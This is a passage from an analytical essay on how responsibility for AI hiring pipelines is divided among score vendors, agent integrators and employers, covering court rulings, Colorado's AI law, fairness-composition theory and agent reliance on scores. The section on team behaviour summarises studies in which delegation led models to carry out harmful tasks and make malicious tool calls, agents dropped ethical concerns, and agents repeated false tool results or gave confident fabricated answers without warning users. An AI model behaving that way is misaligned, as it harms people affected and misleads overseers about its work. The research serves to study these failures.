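*Spirt*, a 1982 decision that Lin partly relied on in her 2024 order, supports this reading. An employer had delegated its retirement benefit calculations to an outside company, which used mortality tables that systematically gave men higher payments. The Second Circuit appeals court held the company liable as the employer's agent. The same court later ruled for CoreLogic, which had applied a landlord's own filter.

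The three courts still disagree about how much the user's reliance on a score matters. SCHUFA's score counts as a decision only if the lender draws strongly on it. Lin let the age-discrimination collective proceed regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. The Second Circuit thought the landlord's own choices broke the causal link between CoreLogic and the refusal. Suppose a recruiter sees a "low" match, reads the CV and rejects the applicant partly because of the match. The vendor could be liable under Lin's approach. Under SCHUFA, it probably would not have made an automated decision, and under CoreLogic, the recruiter's choice would probably break the causal link.

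Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the laws. The Court of Justice was interpreting the word "decision" in a data protection law, Lin was interpreting "agent" in employment laws, and the Second Circuit was interpreting a requirement of direct causation in housing law. Lin has assumed for now that Mobley's allegations are true. If the evidence shows that employers' settings determined the results, the outcome of *Mobley* could be much closer to that of *CoreLogic*.

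Duties are harder to divide when either the score or the cutoff alone could decide the outcome. Suppose an employer raises its cutoff from 0.2 to 0.4, and the model gives an applicant 0.15 when she should have scored 0.3. The employer would still have rejected her if it had kept the old cutoff or if the model had scored her correctly, but not if both had happened.

| | Cutoff of 0.2 | Cutoff of 0.4 |
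|---|---|---|
| Wrong score, 0.15 | Reject | Reject |
| Correct score, 0.3 | Advance | Reject |

The vendor can truthfully say that correcting the score alone would not have got her an interview, and the employer can say the same about restoring the old cutoff. Any rule that divides responsibility by what each company changed must account for such cases, or the applicant could lose against both.

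The vendor can also influence the customer's criterion, as Workday does with HiredScore's letter grades and CoreLogic did with its menu of offence categories. In these cases, it is fairer to say that both companies set the criterion.

### Colorado's attempt to write the division into law

Colorado tried to settle the division of duties in advance with Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024. The bill covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. It required both developers and deployers (the companies that use the systems) to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the systems.

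The detailed duties followed what each side could know and control:

- **Developers** had to give customers documentation on the system's intended uses, training data, known limitations and testing. A developer that learned its system had caused discrimination had to tell the state attorney general and its customers.
- **Deployers** had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and tell people when they were using it. Someone who received an adverse decision was entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human.

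In the hiring example, the vendor would have had to explain what its score was for and how it had tested the score. The employer would have had to use that information to assess its own cutoff and automatic rejections. Because both had a duty of care, the employer could not have defended itself just by saying that the vendor had built the model.

The original duties never took effect. Legislators postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and a federal court stayed enforcement before then. Legislators then replaced the Act with Senate Bill 26-189, due to apply from January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It still requires developers to document their systems, and deployers to notify people and offer them correction and human review. Colorado therefore provides a detailed model of divided duties but no evidence of how well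 they work.

### The problem of many hands

Critics worry that a company whose duty covers one part of the pipeline will look only at that part. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty in government, which he called "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses after a series of errors in its design, software and use.

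Reed and colleagues describe AI failures that arise from several companies' choices, each reasonable on its own, so that no company is fully morally responsible. For example, if an agent rejects job applicants based on a score meant only to set the order in which applications are read, the vendor, the integrator and the employer could each pass an inspection of their own part.

Interviews suggest that many developers do see their responsibility as narrowly as critics fear. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022). The engineers often saw the questions in responsible AI guidelines as someone else's job, earlier or later in the chain. As Widder and Wong summarise the pattern in *Thinking Upstream* (2023), developers early in the chain thought their work was too "general purpose" to need ethical scrutiny, while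 those further down felt unequipped to fix the flaws they inherited.

The interviews are good evidence of how some engineers think about their work when they have few legal duties, but not of what they would do if the law gave each of them a specific duty, and 27 people are too few to estimate how common these attitudes are. A vendor of hiring scores would also find it hard to claim that its product was too general to scrutinise. But the finding about developers further down the chain applies well to the pipeline, because an integrator that discovers a bias in the vendor's score usually can't retrain the model.

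### Overlapping duties and joint liability

One response is to make the duties overlap at each handover. The vendor would have to ask what its customers plan to do with the score, and the integrator would have to check that the vendor had tested the score for that use. Either check would reveal that the agent was about to reject people based on a score meant only for setting the reading order.

Buyers can create some of this overlap. Widder and Nafus suggest that companies become "choosy" customers, routinely asking suppliers for documentation and evidence of how they obtained their data. Widder and Wong add that it is easier to require this of governments than of private buyers, and that governments' choices matter more when AI affects people's freedom. They also cite critics who doubt that documentation can change suppliers' behaviour through market pressure. Documentation is of little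 use if the buyer can't interpret it, or if every competing vendor gives the same vague answers.

When duties overlap, two companies may pay for the same test, or each may skip it because it expects the other to do it.

Another response is joint liability, which would let an applicant claim full compensation from any company that contributed to the harm and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. EU product liability law already uses a version of this rule. If the law treated both companies as having contributed, the applicant in the earlier example, who scored 0.15 against a cutoff of 0.4, would not have to prove whether the score or the cutoff mattered more, and she could not lose simply because each company blamed the other.

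Joint liability makes it easier for applicants to collect damages, but it does not guarantee that anyone will test the pipeline. In the earlier example, each of the three companies expects to pay £30,000, an equal share of the £90,000 in damages. None of them has a reason to fund a £40,000 end-to-end evaluation alone, so the fault goes undetected.

The result changes if the law gives the end-to-end evaluation to one company and makes the others' shares depend on whether it did the work. If the integrator has that duty and skips the evaluation, it can expect to bear the whole £90,000 in the final settlement, so spending £40,000 on the evaluation is worthwhile. This is close to making the integrator answer for the whole pipeline, except that if the integrator goes out of business, the applicants can still claim the £90,000 from the vendor, which will have nobody to recover it from. That risk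 gives the vendor good reason to ask for the integrator's test results before it supplies any scores.

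## Do components that pass alone make a pipeline that passes?

A vendor that asks for the integrator's test results may hope to combine them with its own and skip the end-to-end evaluation. Whether skipping it is safe is the main factual dispute between supporters of component evaluation and those of end-to-end evaluation.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job. To get an interview, an applicant must meet the scoring model's cutoff and then pass the agent's CV check. The vendor and the integrator each test their own filter on all 2,000 applicants, and each filter passes 500 people from each group. In group A, both filters pass the same 500 people. In group B, the filters pass people independently of each other, so the CV check passes only 250 of the 500 who met the cutoff.

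| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the scoring model | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Pass the CV check, tested alone | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Pass both | 500 | 250 | 0.5 |

Each company can truthfully report equal pass rates for both groups while the pipeline's ratio falls far below the US four-fifths threshold. This could happen if both filters reward the same well-known employers on group A's CVs but each responds to different things on group B's. Pass rates alone can't rule this out, because when each filter would pass 500 of the same 1,000 people, the number who pass both can be anything from 0 to 500.

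The chance of passing both filters is:

**P(pass both) = P(pass score) × P(pass CV check, given a passing score)**

The integrator tested the CV check on all applicants, but in use the check receives only those whom the scoring model has passed. Testing it on only those applicants would have shown a pass rate of 100% in group A and 50% in group B. A component evaluation can therefore catch this fault if it uses the inputs the component will receive in use. To run that evaluation here, the integrator needs the vendor's scores for its test applicants.

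A pipeline can also fail without any unusual overlap. Suppose several filters act independently within each group and each has a ratio of 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold. Two in a row have a combined ratio of 0.81, which still passes, but three have a combined ratio of 0.73, which fails.

### What the theory of fair composition proves

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied when fair parts make a fair whole. Their main standard is individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. Let D(u, v) measure how different two people are for the task at hand, with 0 meaning equally qualified, and let p_u and p_v be their chances of a positive result. A classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people:

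**|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)**

Fair classifiers can produce unfair results when they compete for the same people. Suppose two women are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show its advert to each of them with probability 0.5. A grocery delivery service bids for one woman, a new mother, with probability 0.8 and for the other with probability 0.2, and it always outbids the employer when both bid. The mother then sees the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the other woman with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

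Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks on which people differ, and any rule for choosing between competing bids, some pair of individually fair classifiers gives an unfair result. Other pairs may give fair results, but Dwork and Ilvento note that researchers have observed the problem in real online advertising. A simple remedy is to pick one advertiser at random for each person and run only that advertiser's classifier. The advertisers don't need to coordinate, but they show fewer adverts overall.

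In a hiring pipeline, an applicant has to pass every stage. Someone who applies to several employers needs only one acceptance. The two cases behave differently, as these figures for two applicants and two independent decisions show:

| Chances at each decision | Gap at one decision | Gap in passing at least one | Gap in passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

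If D is 0.10 for these two people, each decision is fair alone, but one of the combinations in each row is not. Dwork and Ilvento found a condition that keeps the "at least one" case fair. If a set of classifiers is fair taken together and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of at least one acceptance, the set stays fair when another fair classifier is added that also accepts each person with at least a 50% chance. By the same algebra, a pipeline of two independent, fair stages keeps the gap within D if everyone's chance of passing each stage is at most 50%.

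Many hiring filters are that strict, but the US guidelines compare ratios. In the bottom row, one applicant is twice as likely as the other to pass each stage and four times as likely to pass both. A pipeline can therefore satisfy the condition for individual fairness and still fail the four-fifths test.

Equal average acceptance rates at one stage also don't show which group a pipeline will favour, because that depends on how the stages are combined. In an example from the paper, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of group A has a 50% chance and half has 100%, so both groups average 75%. If everyone applies twice, 93.75% of group B gets at least one acceptance, compared with 87.5% of group A. If they must pass both stages instead, group A is ahead, by 62.5% to 56.25%.

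An end-to-end evaluation can miss unfairness as well. Suppose the employer in the advertising example notices that too few women see its advert and bids more for all women. The advert then reaches enough women without young children to make the overall figures for men and women equal, but the grocery service still outbids the employer for most mothers. The pipeline would pass a test that compared only men and women, and the employer may not be allowed to collect the data on who is a parent that a more detailed test would need.

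In another theoretical paper, *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) considered an employer that chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. They used a relaxed form of equal opportunity, the standard that qualified people should have the same chance regardless of their group. They found that combining fair stages does not always produce a fair pipeline, but identified circumstances in which it does.

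*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies chains in which people drop out and later decisions depend on who is left, as when a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Unfairness can become arbitrarily large with just two stages, and simple audits can miss it. The paper shows that ensuring fairness requires some coordination in how the stages are designed, but its constructions leave later stages flexible, so a vendor would not need to know the whole pipeline before building its model.

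### Explanations and fairness choices in longer chains

Explanations can also get worse as they pass between companies. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) considers an employer that must explain a hiring decision without direct access to its suppliers' models. Each supplier estimates how much a small change in each input would change its model's output. The next company multiplies that estimate by the one for its own model, and so on down the chain. Every estimate contains some error, and multiplying the estimates compounds it.

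For a straight chain of d models, the paper bounds the expected squared error of the final explanation:

**final error ≤ C₃^(d−1) × upstream error + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))**

The constant C₃ depends on how strongly each model responds to its inputs and how noisy each estimate is, and C₄ reflects the error that each extra step adds. Hopkins and colleagues describe this as exponential growth and construct a case that reaches the bound exactly, but the upstream error grows only if C₃ is greater than 1. If C₃ is 1.5, a chain of two models multiplies the upstream error by up to 1.5, and a chain of five by up to about 5. Upstream error can therefore grow much less with one scoring model and one agent than in a long chain of suppliers.

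In simulations using artificial data with 12 features, small neural networks formed branching chains of different depths and widths. Each of 50 trials compared explanations for 100 inputs. As the chains grew longer or wider, the combined explanations aligned less closely in direction with explanations computed with access to the whole system, and the median squared error rose. People who followed a combined explanation would also have to change more about themselves to reverse the decision. The simulations are good evidence for the direction of these effects but not for their size in a commercial hiring product.

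An employer could avoid the problem by querying the assembled pipeline directly, but one explanation typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries, and suppliers may charge for each.

In the paper's other study, Hopkins and colleagues examined how an upstream developer's choice about fairness limits the companies that build on its model. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell waterbirds from land birds, with the background, water or land, standing in for a protected characteristic. An upstream developer trained a base model with a penalty for treating the two backgrounds differently, and a downstream developer then retrained only the final layer with a penalty of its own. The researchers varied the penalty strengths from 0 to 25.6, used three definitions of fairness, and ran 20 repeats of the upstream training.

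The stronger the upstream penalty was, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness the downstream developer could reach. The upstream definition of fairness affected those options more than the downstream one did, and using the same definition at both stages brought no consistent benefit. Downstream developers could also undo the upstream fairness. A theorem in the paper suggests why this has a cost:

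**(ε_v / ε_p) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C₆**

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the weights in the retrained layer. The tolerances ε_p and ε_v limit how much the upstream and downstream models, respectively, may depend on one protected characteristic, and η_v limits how much the downstream model may depend on another. Undoing the upstream constraint raises ε_v, which requires larger weights, but the developer's own strict standard makes η_v small, which requires smaller weights.

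This evidence applies most directly to a vendor that adapts a general-purpose model into a scoring model. The vendor can't rely on the developer's fairness test, and a choice the developer made may prevent the vendor from meeting its own target. Retraining the whole model would give the vendor more freedom than the bird experiment allowed. The finding doesn't justify ignoring fairness upstream, since Hopkins and colleagues expect any design choice, including the choice to ignore fairness, to affect later developers.

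### Models that behave differently in a team

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared how six language models handled 49 harmful tasks alone and in a team. The tasks covered areas such as hacking, privacy and biological hazards. Each model first received the tasks alone. Then one copy of the model received each task and could delegate it to another copy, which saw only the delegated instruction.

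| Model | Fully carried out the task alone | Second copy fully carried out the delegated instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

The changes for Gemini and Kimi amount to two tasks each, which could easily be chance. The changes for DeepSeek and Qwen are too large to be chance, but delegation may not fully explain them, because the delegating copy was also under pressure to perform, such as a deadline. The two columns also measure slightly different things. GPT-5 usually removed the harmful intent before delegating, so some of the instructions its second copy carried out may have been harmless. But when Ying and colleagues gave the second copy tools, GPT-5 made malicious tool calls on 34.7% of tasks, DeepSeek on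 65.3%, and Claude on none.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, which makes Claude, compared single models with teams on more ordinary business tasks. There were ten consulting projects and two software projects, each of which tempted the model to meet a business goal unethically. For example, one software project was to build a system to decide which intensive care patients should be treated for sepsis, with treatment costing eight times as much as discharge.

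Teams built from Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single models on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting projects, single models scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single models also refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. An AI model did the grading, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave single models an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38.

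The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. Agents that raised concerns were sometimes ignored and then left off later emails. Reviewers often approved the work after only running the existing tests.

The newer Claude Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on the consulting and sepsis tasks. In consulting, the ethics penalty for working in a team fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale. On the remaining task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Opus 4.5 was more ethical both alone and in a team, but the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, so a result for one model or task is weak evidence about another.

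*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 300 computer tasks in which the user's request was innocent but the context made it dangerous, such as a request to forward a document that contains passwords. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73.0% of the tasks. The rate rose to 92.7% in a team where GPT-5 split up the work and Claude operated the computer. GPT-5 may explain part of the increase, but the rate was still about 91% when Claude did both jobs, calculated from the paper's separate results for two groups of tasks. The team could take up to 25 steps, compared with 15 for Claude alone, which gave it more opportunity to finish a harmful task.

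Other researchers have found similar effects in different set-ups. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of language models and harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and found that safety depended on the combination. Even the safest model took unsafe actions, and its results changed when it was moved to another harness. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found more safety violations when agents worked together than when they worked alone.

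The study closest to automated scoring is *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), in which models debated predictions about people's income or credit risk. Three models that each had a bias of 0.115 or less formed a group with a bias above 0.13. A different group was less biased than any of its members.

These experiments show that testing models separately does not reliably predict how they will behave together, though they do not show that combining models usually makes them worse. None of the experiments connects a conventional scoring model to an agent that acts on its scores. In several, the harm seems to come from context lost when one model hands work to another. A match score of 0.15 carries even less context than a written instruction, so the same problem could easily arise in hiring unless the agent also reads the application.

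### When component results do add up

One argument for evaluating components separately is that their results can sometimes guarantee a minimum reliability for the whole pipeline. If a pipeline works whenever all its components work, its failure rate is at most the sum of theirs. Two components that each work 99% of the time therefore make a pipeline that works at least 98% of the time, however their failures overlap. The guarantee weakens as components become less reliable, and four components that each work 75% of the time could, in the worst case, make a pipeline that never works.

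Engineers often estimate a pipeline's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its components, which assumes that the components fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested that assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Their failures were less correlated when one agent used a different model. Choosing that model from another company made no detectable further difference.

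The effect of shared failures depends on the downstream agent's job. Suppose each agent fails on 10% of tasks. If the downstream agent is there to catch mistakes, what matters is how often both fail, which would be 1% of the time if their failures were independent but is about 9.5% with the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues found. If each agent has its own job to do, the overlap helps, because the pipeline works about 89.5% of the time instead of the 81% expected under independence. An employer should therefore be wary of counting an agent as a safeguard against bad scores when the agent and the scorer are built on the same general-purpose model.

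Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring how often components succeed together and calculating the lowest pipeline reliability consistent with the results. For one four-stage pipeline, taking fourteen measurements instead of ten raised the guaranteed minimum from about 25% to 41%. These measurements require running the components together, so this is not purely component evaluation.

It is hard to ensure that a pipeline works whenever its components work. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its legs and software both met their specifications. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to write specifications that fit together. Each component guarantees a behaviour as long as its inputs stay within stated bounds. Components that pass then make a pipeline that passes if each guarantee satisfies the next component's assumptions and the guarantees together imply the result the pipeline needs.

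| Party | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Applicants resemble the pool it tested | At every score, the share of people who are qualified is within 0.03 of the score |
| Integrator | Every application has a score from the approved model | The agent rejects everyone below the cutoff and nobody else |
| Employer | The vendor's and integrator's guarantees hold | The cutoff is 0.2 |

So at every score, fewer than 23% of the people the pipeline rejects are qualified. Nobody has to test the assembled pipeline to know this. But if the employer starts advertising somewhere new and the applicants change, the vendor's assumption may fail, and then the conclusion no longer follows, even though no software has changed. Someone has to keep checking the assumptions. The method also explains what went wrong with the two filters. The integrator's result assumed that the CV check would run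 on every applicant, but the scoring model sent it only some.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proves that a system meets its specification if every component follows its own rules and every connection between components enforces suitable joint rules. The proof was checked with Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. It applies to a real product only if the software matches the mathematical model, and it covers only what the specification says. Gopinath also warns that a system could satisfy a list of prohibitions by refusing every useful task. Similarly, a hiring agent could satisfy a ban on wrongful rejections by rejecting nobody, so the specification must include what the agent has to achieve.

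A language model can't be guaranteed to follow a rule every time, but its contract can specify probabilities. Under the contracts Bhardwaj and colleagues describe, the probability that an agent keeps its hard rules throughout a session must meet a stated minimum. The agent may break soft rules if it is likely to recover within a set number of steps.

Assume-guarantee reasoning works best for properties that companies can define and measure, such as calibration or the range of a score. It helps much less with the failures that Shen and colleagues observed, in which agents dropped ethical constraints that nobody had written into their part of the job.

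### Component tests that track the pipeline

Another approach is to design component tests that predict the result of the whole pipeline. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) does this to improve systems made of several AI components, learning a separate reward for each one. The method runs the system as far as a given component, generates two alternative outputs and runs the rest of the system on each to see which gives the better final result. A model trained on these comparisons learns to predict which outputs will help the system. Developers can then improve a component by testing it mostly against its own reward.

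Across five systems, including medical question answering, product recommendation and code generation, Optimas beat the best alternative by an average of 11.92%, with gains ranging from 1.8% to 22.1%. Its learned rewards picked the output that led to the better final result 77.96% of the time. GPT-4o, which judged the outputs after seeing 20 examples, did so 49.52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. How good a component's output looks can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the pipeline.

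Optimas still depends on end-to-end evaluation. The rewards for one component go out of date when another changes, so the method keeps updating them with new runs of the system. It also accepts a change only if the whole system does better on a validation set. It can still settle on a configuration that no single change would improve, although changing two components together might.

To use this approach in hiring, a vendor would need access to the integrator's agent and the employer's settings. The rewards would also depend on which final result the companies chose to measure. In one question-answering system, Optimas learned to favour short answers because the formula scored them higher. A hiring system that measured only recruiter time could learn to favour scores that lead to more rejections.

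### When two faults cancel out

End-to-end evaluation can make the opposite mistake and pass a pipeline because one fault hides another. Suppose every score from a vendor's model is 0.2 too high. The employer wants to interview anyone with at least a 20% chance of being qualified, but has set its cutoff at 0.4. The pipeline picks the people the employer wants, so it passes. If the vendor then releases a new model with accurate scores and the employer keeps the same cutoff, the pipeline will reject applicants whose chance is at least 20% but below 40%.

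| | Cutoff of 0.4 | Cutoff of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, scores 0.2 too high | Advances people with at least a 20% chance, as intended | Advances everyone |
| New model, accurate scores | Rejects everyone with less than a 40% chance | Advances people with at least a 20% chance, as intended |

If 1,000 applicants each have a 20–40% chance of being qualified, averaging 30%, the updated pipeline rejects about 300 qualified people whom the old one would have interviewed. The new model is better by any component evaluation. A calibration test would have found the fault in the old model and shown the employer that its pipeline worked only by luck.

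Real combinations can depend on their parts in a similar way. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, the group was less biased than any of its members, but replacing one member, even with a less biased model, might remove that advantage. In the delegation experiment by Ying and colleagues, GPT-5 fully carried out 36.7% of the tasks when another copy of GPT-5 gave the instructions, but 61.2% when a more permissive model did. A safety result for the first pair would have been weak evidence about the second.

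An employer that learns only about faults would not know to check its cutoff when the vendor improves the model. The vendor would have to announce improvements too, early enough for someone to repeat the end-to-end evaluation before the new model starts scoring applicants.

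## Does the acting agent correct a bad score or carry it through?

A qualified applicant wrongly given a score of 0.15 loses the interview only if the agent follows the score. If agents, or the people supervising them, reliably catch bad scores, placing the duties on whoever acts could be enough. If they follow whatever score they receive, the vendor's model has in effect made the decision, much as SCHUFA's did when lenders drew strongly on its scores. Whether bad scores get corrected also matters for an integrator responsible for the whole pipeline, and for any rule that divides the duties and counts the agent as a safeguard.

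### Telling reliance from agreement

As the SCHUFA example showed, high agreement doesn't prove reliance. An agent whose actions match the score's recommendation 95% of the time may be reaching the same conclusions from the applications themselves. To measure reliance, a tester changes only the score:

**reliance = applications where the action changes when only the score changes / applications tested**

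The two scores being compared should fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, because moving from 0.3 to 0.4 should make no difference when the cutoff is 0.2. Language models also sometimes act differently on identical inputs, so the tester should run the agent several times with each score and allow for variation that occurs even when the score stays the same.

Suppose two agents each process 1,000 applications. One mostly decides from the CV and uses the score only in 30 borderline cases. The other rejects anyone who has a low score or lacks a required driving licence. A hundred applicants have no licence, half with high scores and half with low ones.

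| | Agent that mostly reads the CV | Agent that mostly follows the score |
|---|---|---|
| Action matches the score's recommendation | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Action changes when the tester reverses the recommendation | 30 (3%) | 900 (90%) |

If a fault gave low scores to 100 qualified applicants with typical CVs, the CV-reading agent would wrongly reject about three of them, while the other agent would reject all 100.

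People are harder to test, because a recruiter who sees the same CV twice may remember it. Researchers often record a person's first answer, show the AI's advice and count how often the person switches. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) concentrates on cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, because cases where they agreed don't clearly show reliance. Asking about trust can't replace testing, at least with language models. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts more trustworthy than algorithms but tended to delegate to the algorithm, even when the experts had performed better.

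Low reliance doesn't mean that an agent corrects errors, since it may ignore good scores as well as bad ones. Let e be the share of scores that recommend the wrong action, c the share of those that the agent corrects, and d the share of right recommendations that it wrongly overrides. Then:

**pipeline error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × d**

If 10% of scores are wrong and the agent corrects half of them but also overrides 10% of the correct scores, the error rate rises from 10% to 14%. This agent would reduce errors only if it overrode fewer than about 5.6% of the correct scores.

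### How agents handle a wrong score

Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, ran almost exactly this reliance test on a pipeline that looks for money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. An upstream model gives each transaction a risk score, and a language model then judges whether to flag it. The researchers showed the judge the same evidence with a score of either 0.10 or 0.90. Some cases described the facts in readable language, while others contained only the anonymous numerical features of real transactions. The researchers tested both the pipeline's own prompt, which told the judge to match its verdict to the risk level, and a neutral prompt, which described the score as an uncertain estimate.

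The table shows how many percentage points more often each model flagged a case at the higher score. A value of 100 means the verdict always followed the score.

| Model | Readable facts, pipeline prompt | Readable facts, neutral prompt | Anonymous features, pipeline prompt | Anonymous features, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
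| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Qwen2.5 14B never flagged a real transaction under the neutral prompt, so its zero is not a sign of good judgement. Following the score can also be reasonable when the rest of the evidence is unreadable. The results are more worrying in readable cases where the score contradicted the facts. In those cases, Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in the pipeline, followed the wrong score 96% of the time, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5 14B and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B.

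The pipeline as a whole relied on the transaction score much less than one of its components did. When Chaughule and colleagues raised the transaction score shown to Llama 3.1 8B from 0.1 to 0.9, the model went from flagging nothing to flagging everything, but the pipeline's final flags rose by only 3.7 percentage points. A later check cancelled most of the model's flags, and a fixed rule based on a separate score for the wallets involved produced most of the rest. Formal reports of suspicious activity were much more sensitive to the transaction score, because another fixed rule used it directly. An employer should therefore measure reliance separately for each action that matters, such as rejections and interview invitations.

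### Wrong answers from tools and other models

A match score reaches an agent much as a search result or another model's report does. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models altered results from a web search, from another language model that summarised documents, and from a code-running tool. They counted how often each model repeated the false information in its final answer.

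| Source of the false information | Repeated it | Repeated it on items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code tool | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, for example, but several changed their answer to Albert II after seeing the altered search results. Stronger models also repeated false search results. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so about half the time, and on 33–40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

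Sometimes the models noticed the error and repeated it anyway. In runs where two Qwen reasoning models repeated a wrong figure from the code tool, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88–96% of cases and stated the correct value there in 64–73%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers containing false information included a warning to the user. An employer that sees only an agent's actions would miss doubts that the integrator could find in the logs.

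*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents treated something as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of that 58.8% was probably general suspicion rather than detection. A wrong score of 0.15 is still a valid number, so agents are more likely to miss it than an error that produces an explicit message.

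*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with deliberate faults. The four agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of runs and gave a confident wrong answer in 6–26%. Agents tended to admit failure when a tool refused a request outright, but when a tool returned partial data, they gave confident wrong answers in up to 38% of runs. A scoring model that reads only half a CV but still returns a score would produce a similar fault.

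### How an error grows

An agent can also make a false figure look better supported than it was. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) inserted 346 wrong numbers into the first agent's output in a four-agent chain that wrote financial reports. The second agent used them to calculate growth rates, the third wrote a narrative explaining those rates, and the last reviewed the report without access to the original documents. GPT-4o, a separate checker, spotted 72.0% of the wrong numbers in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report.

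With no checks, 60.7% of the wrong numbers remained at the end. A check on the finished report reduced this to 58.4%, and checks after every agent to 16.2%. The comparison somewhat favours early checks, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. The checks also compared the numbers with known correct values, which an employer doesn't have for match scores. Still, the experiment shows why a reviewer needs the original application. If an agent turns a score of 0.15 into "your experience does not match the role", a recruiter who sees only that sentence can't tell that the agent never looked at the applicant's experience.

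*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents that benefited from accurate feedback could do worse with persistently misleading feedback than with none. An employer should therefore compare its pipeline both with the same agent working from the CV alone and with the pipeline when the scores are right.

### What makes an agent check

**Access to readable evidence** made the largest difference in the money-laundering experiment, particularly for the bigger models. Under the pipeline's own prompt, Llama 3.1 70B followed the score completely when the features were anonymous but mostly ignored it when the facts were readable. By analogy, giving a hiring agent the full CV should reduce its reliance on the score, unless it is instructed to apply the cutoff regardless of the CV.

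Stated confidence had little effect on how often models repeated false search results. When Yang and colleagues labelled the results as only 10% reliable, six models repeated them 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 75.4% without a label. The rate was 70.3% when the label was "Low" and 74.9% when it was "High". A vendor that sends a confidence level with each score can't assume that the agent will use it.

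Specific reasons can help an acting agent catch a bad score, but they help more against false warnings than false reassurances. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had language models audit computer code alongside true or false notes from an analysis tool. The models often responded to a false warning of a missing safety check by looking for the check and finding it. They tended to accept false notes that a check was present, and their detection of real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points. A hiring agent might similarly catch a false claim that an applicant has no licence, because the CV shows one, but a score of 0.15 without reasons would give it no specific claim to check.

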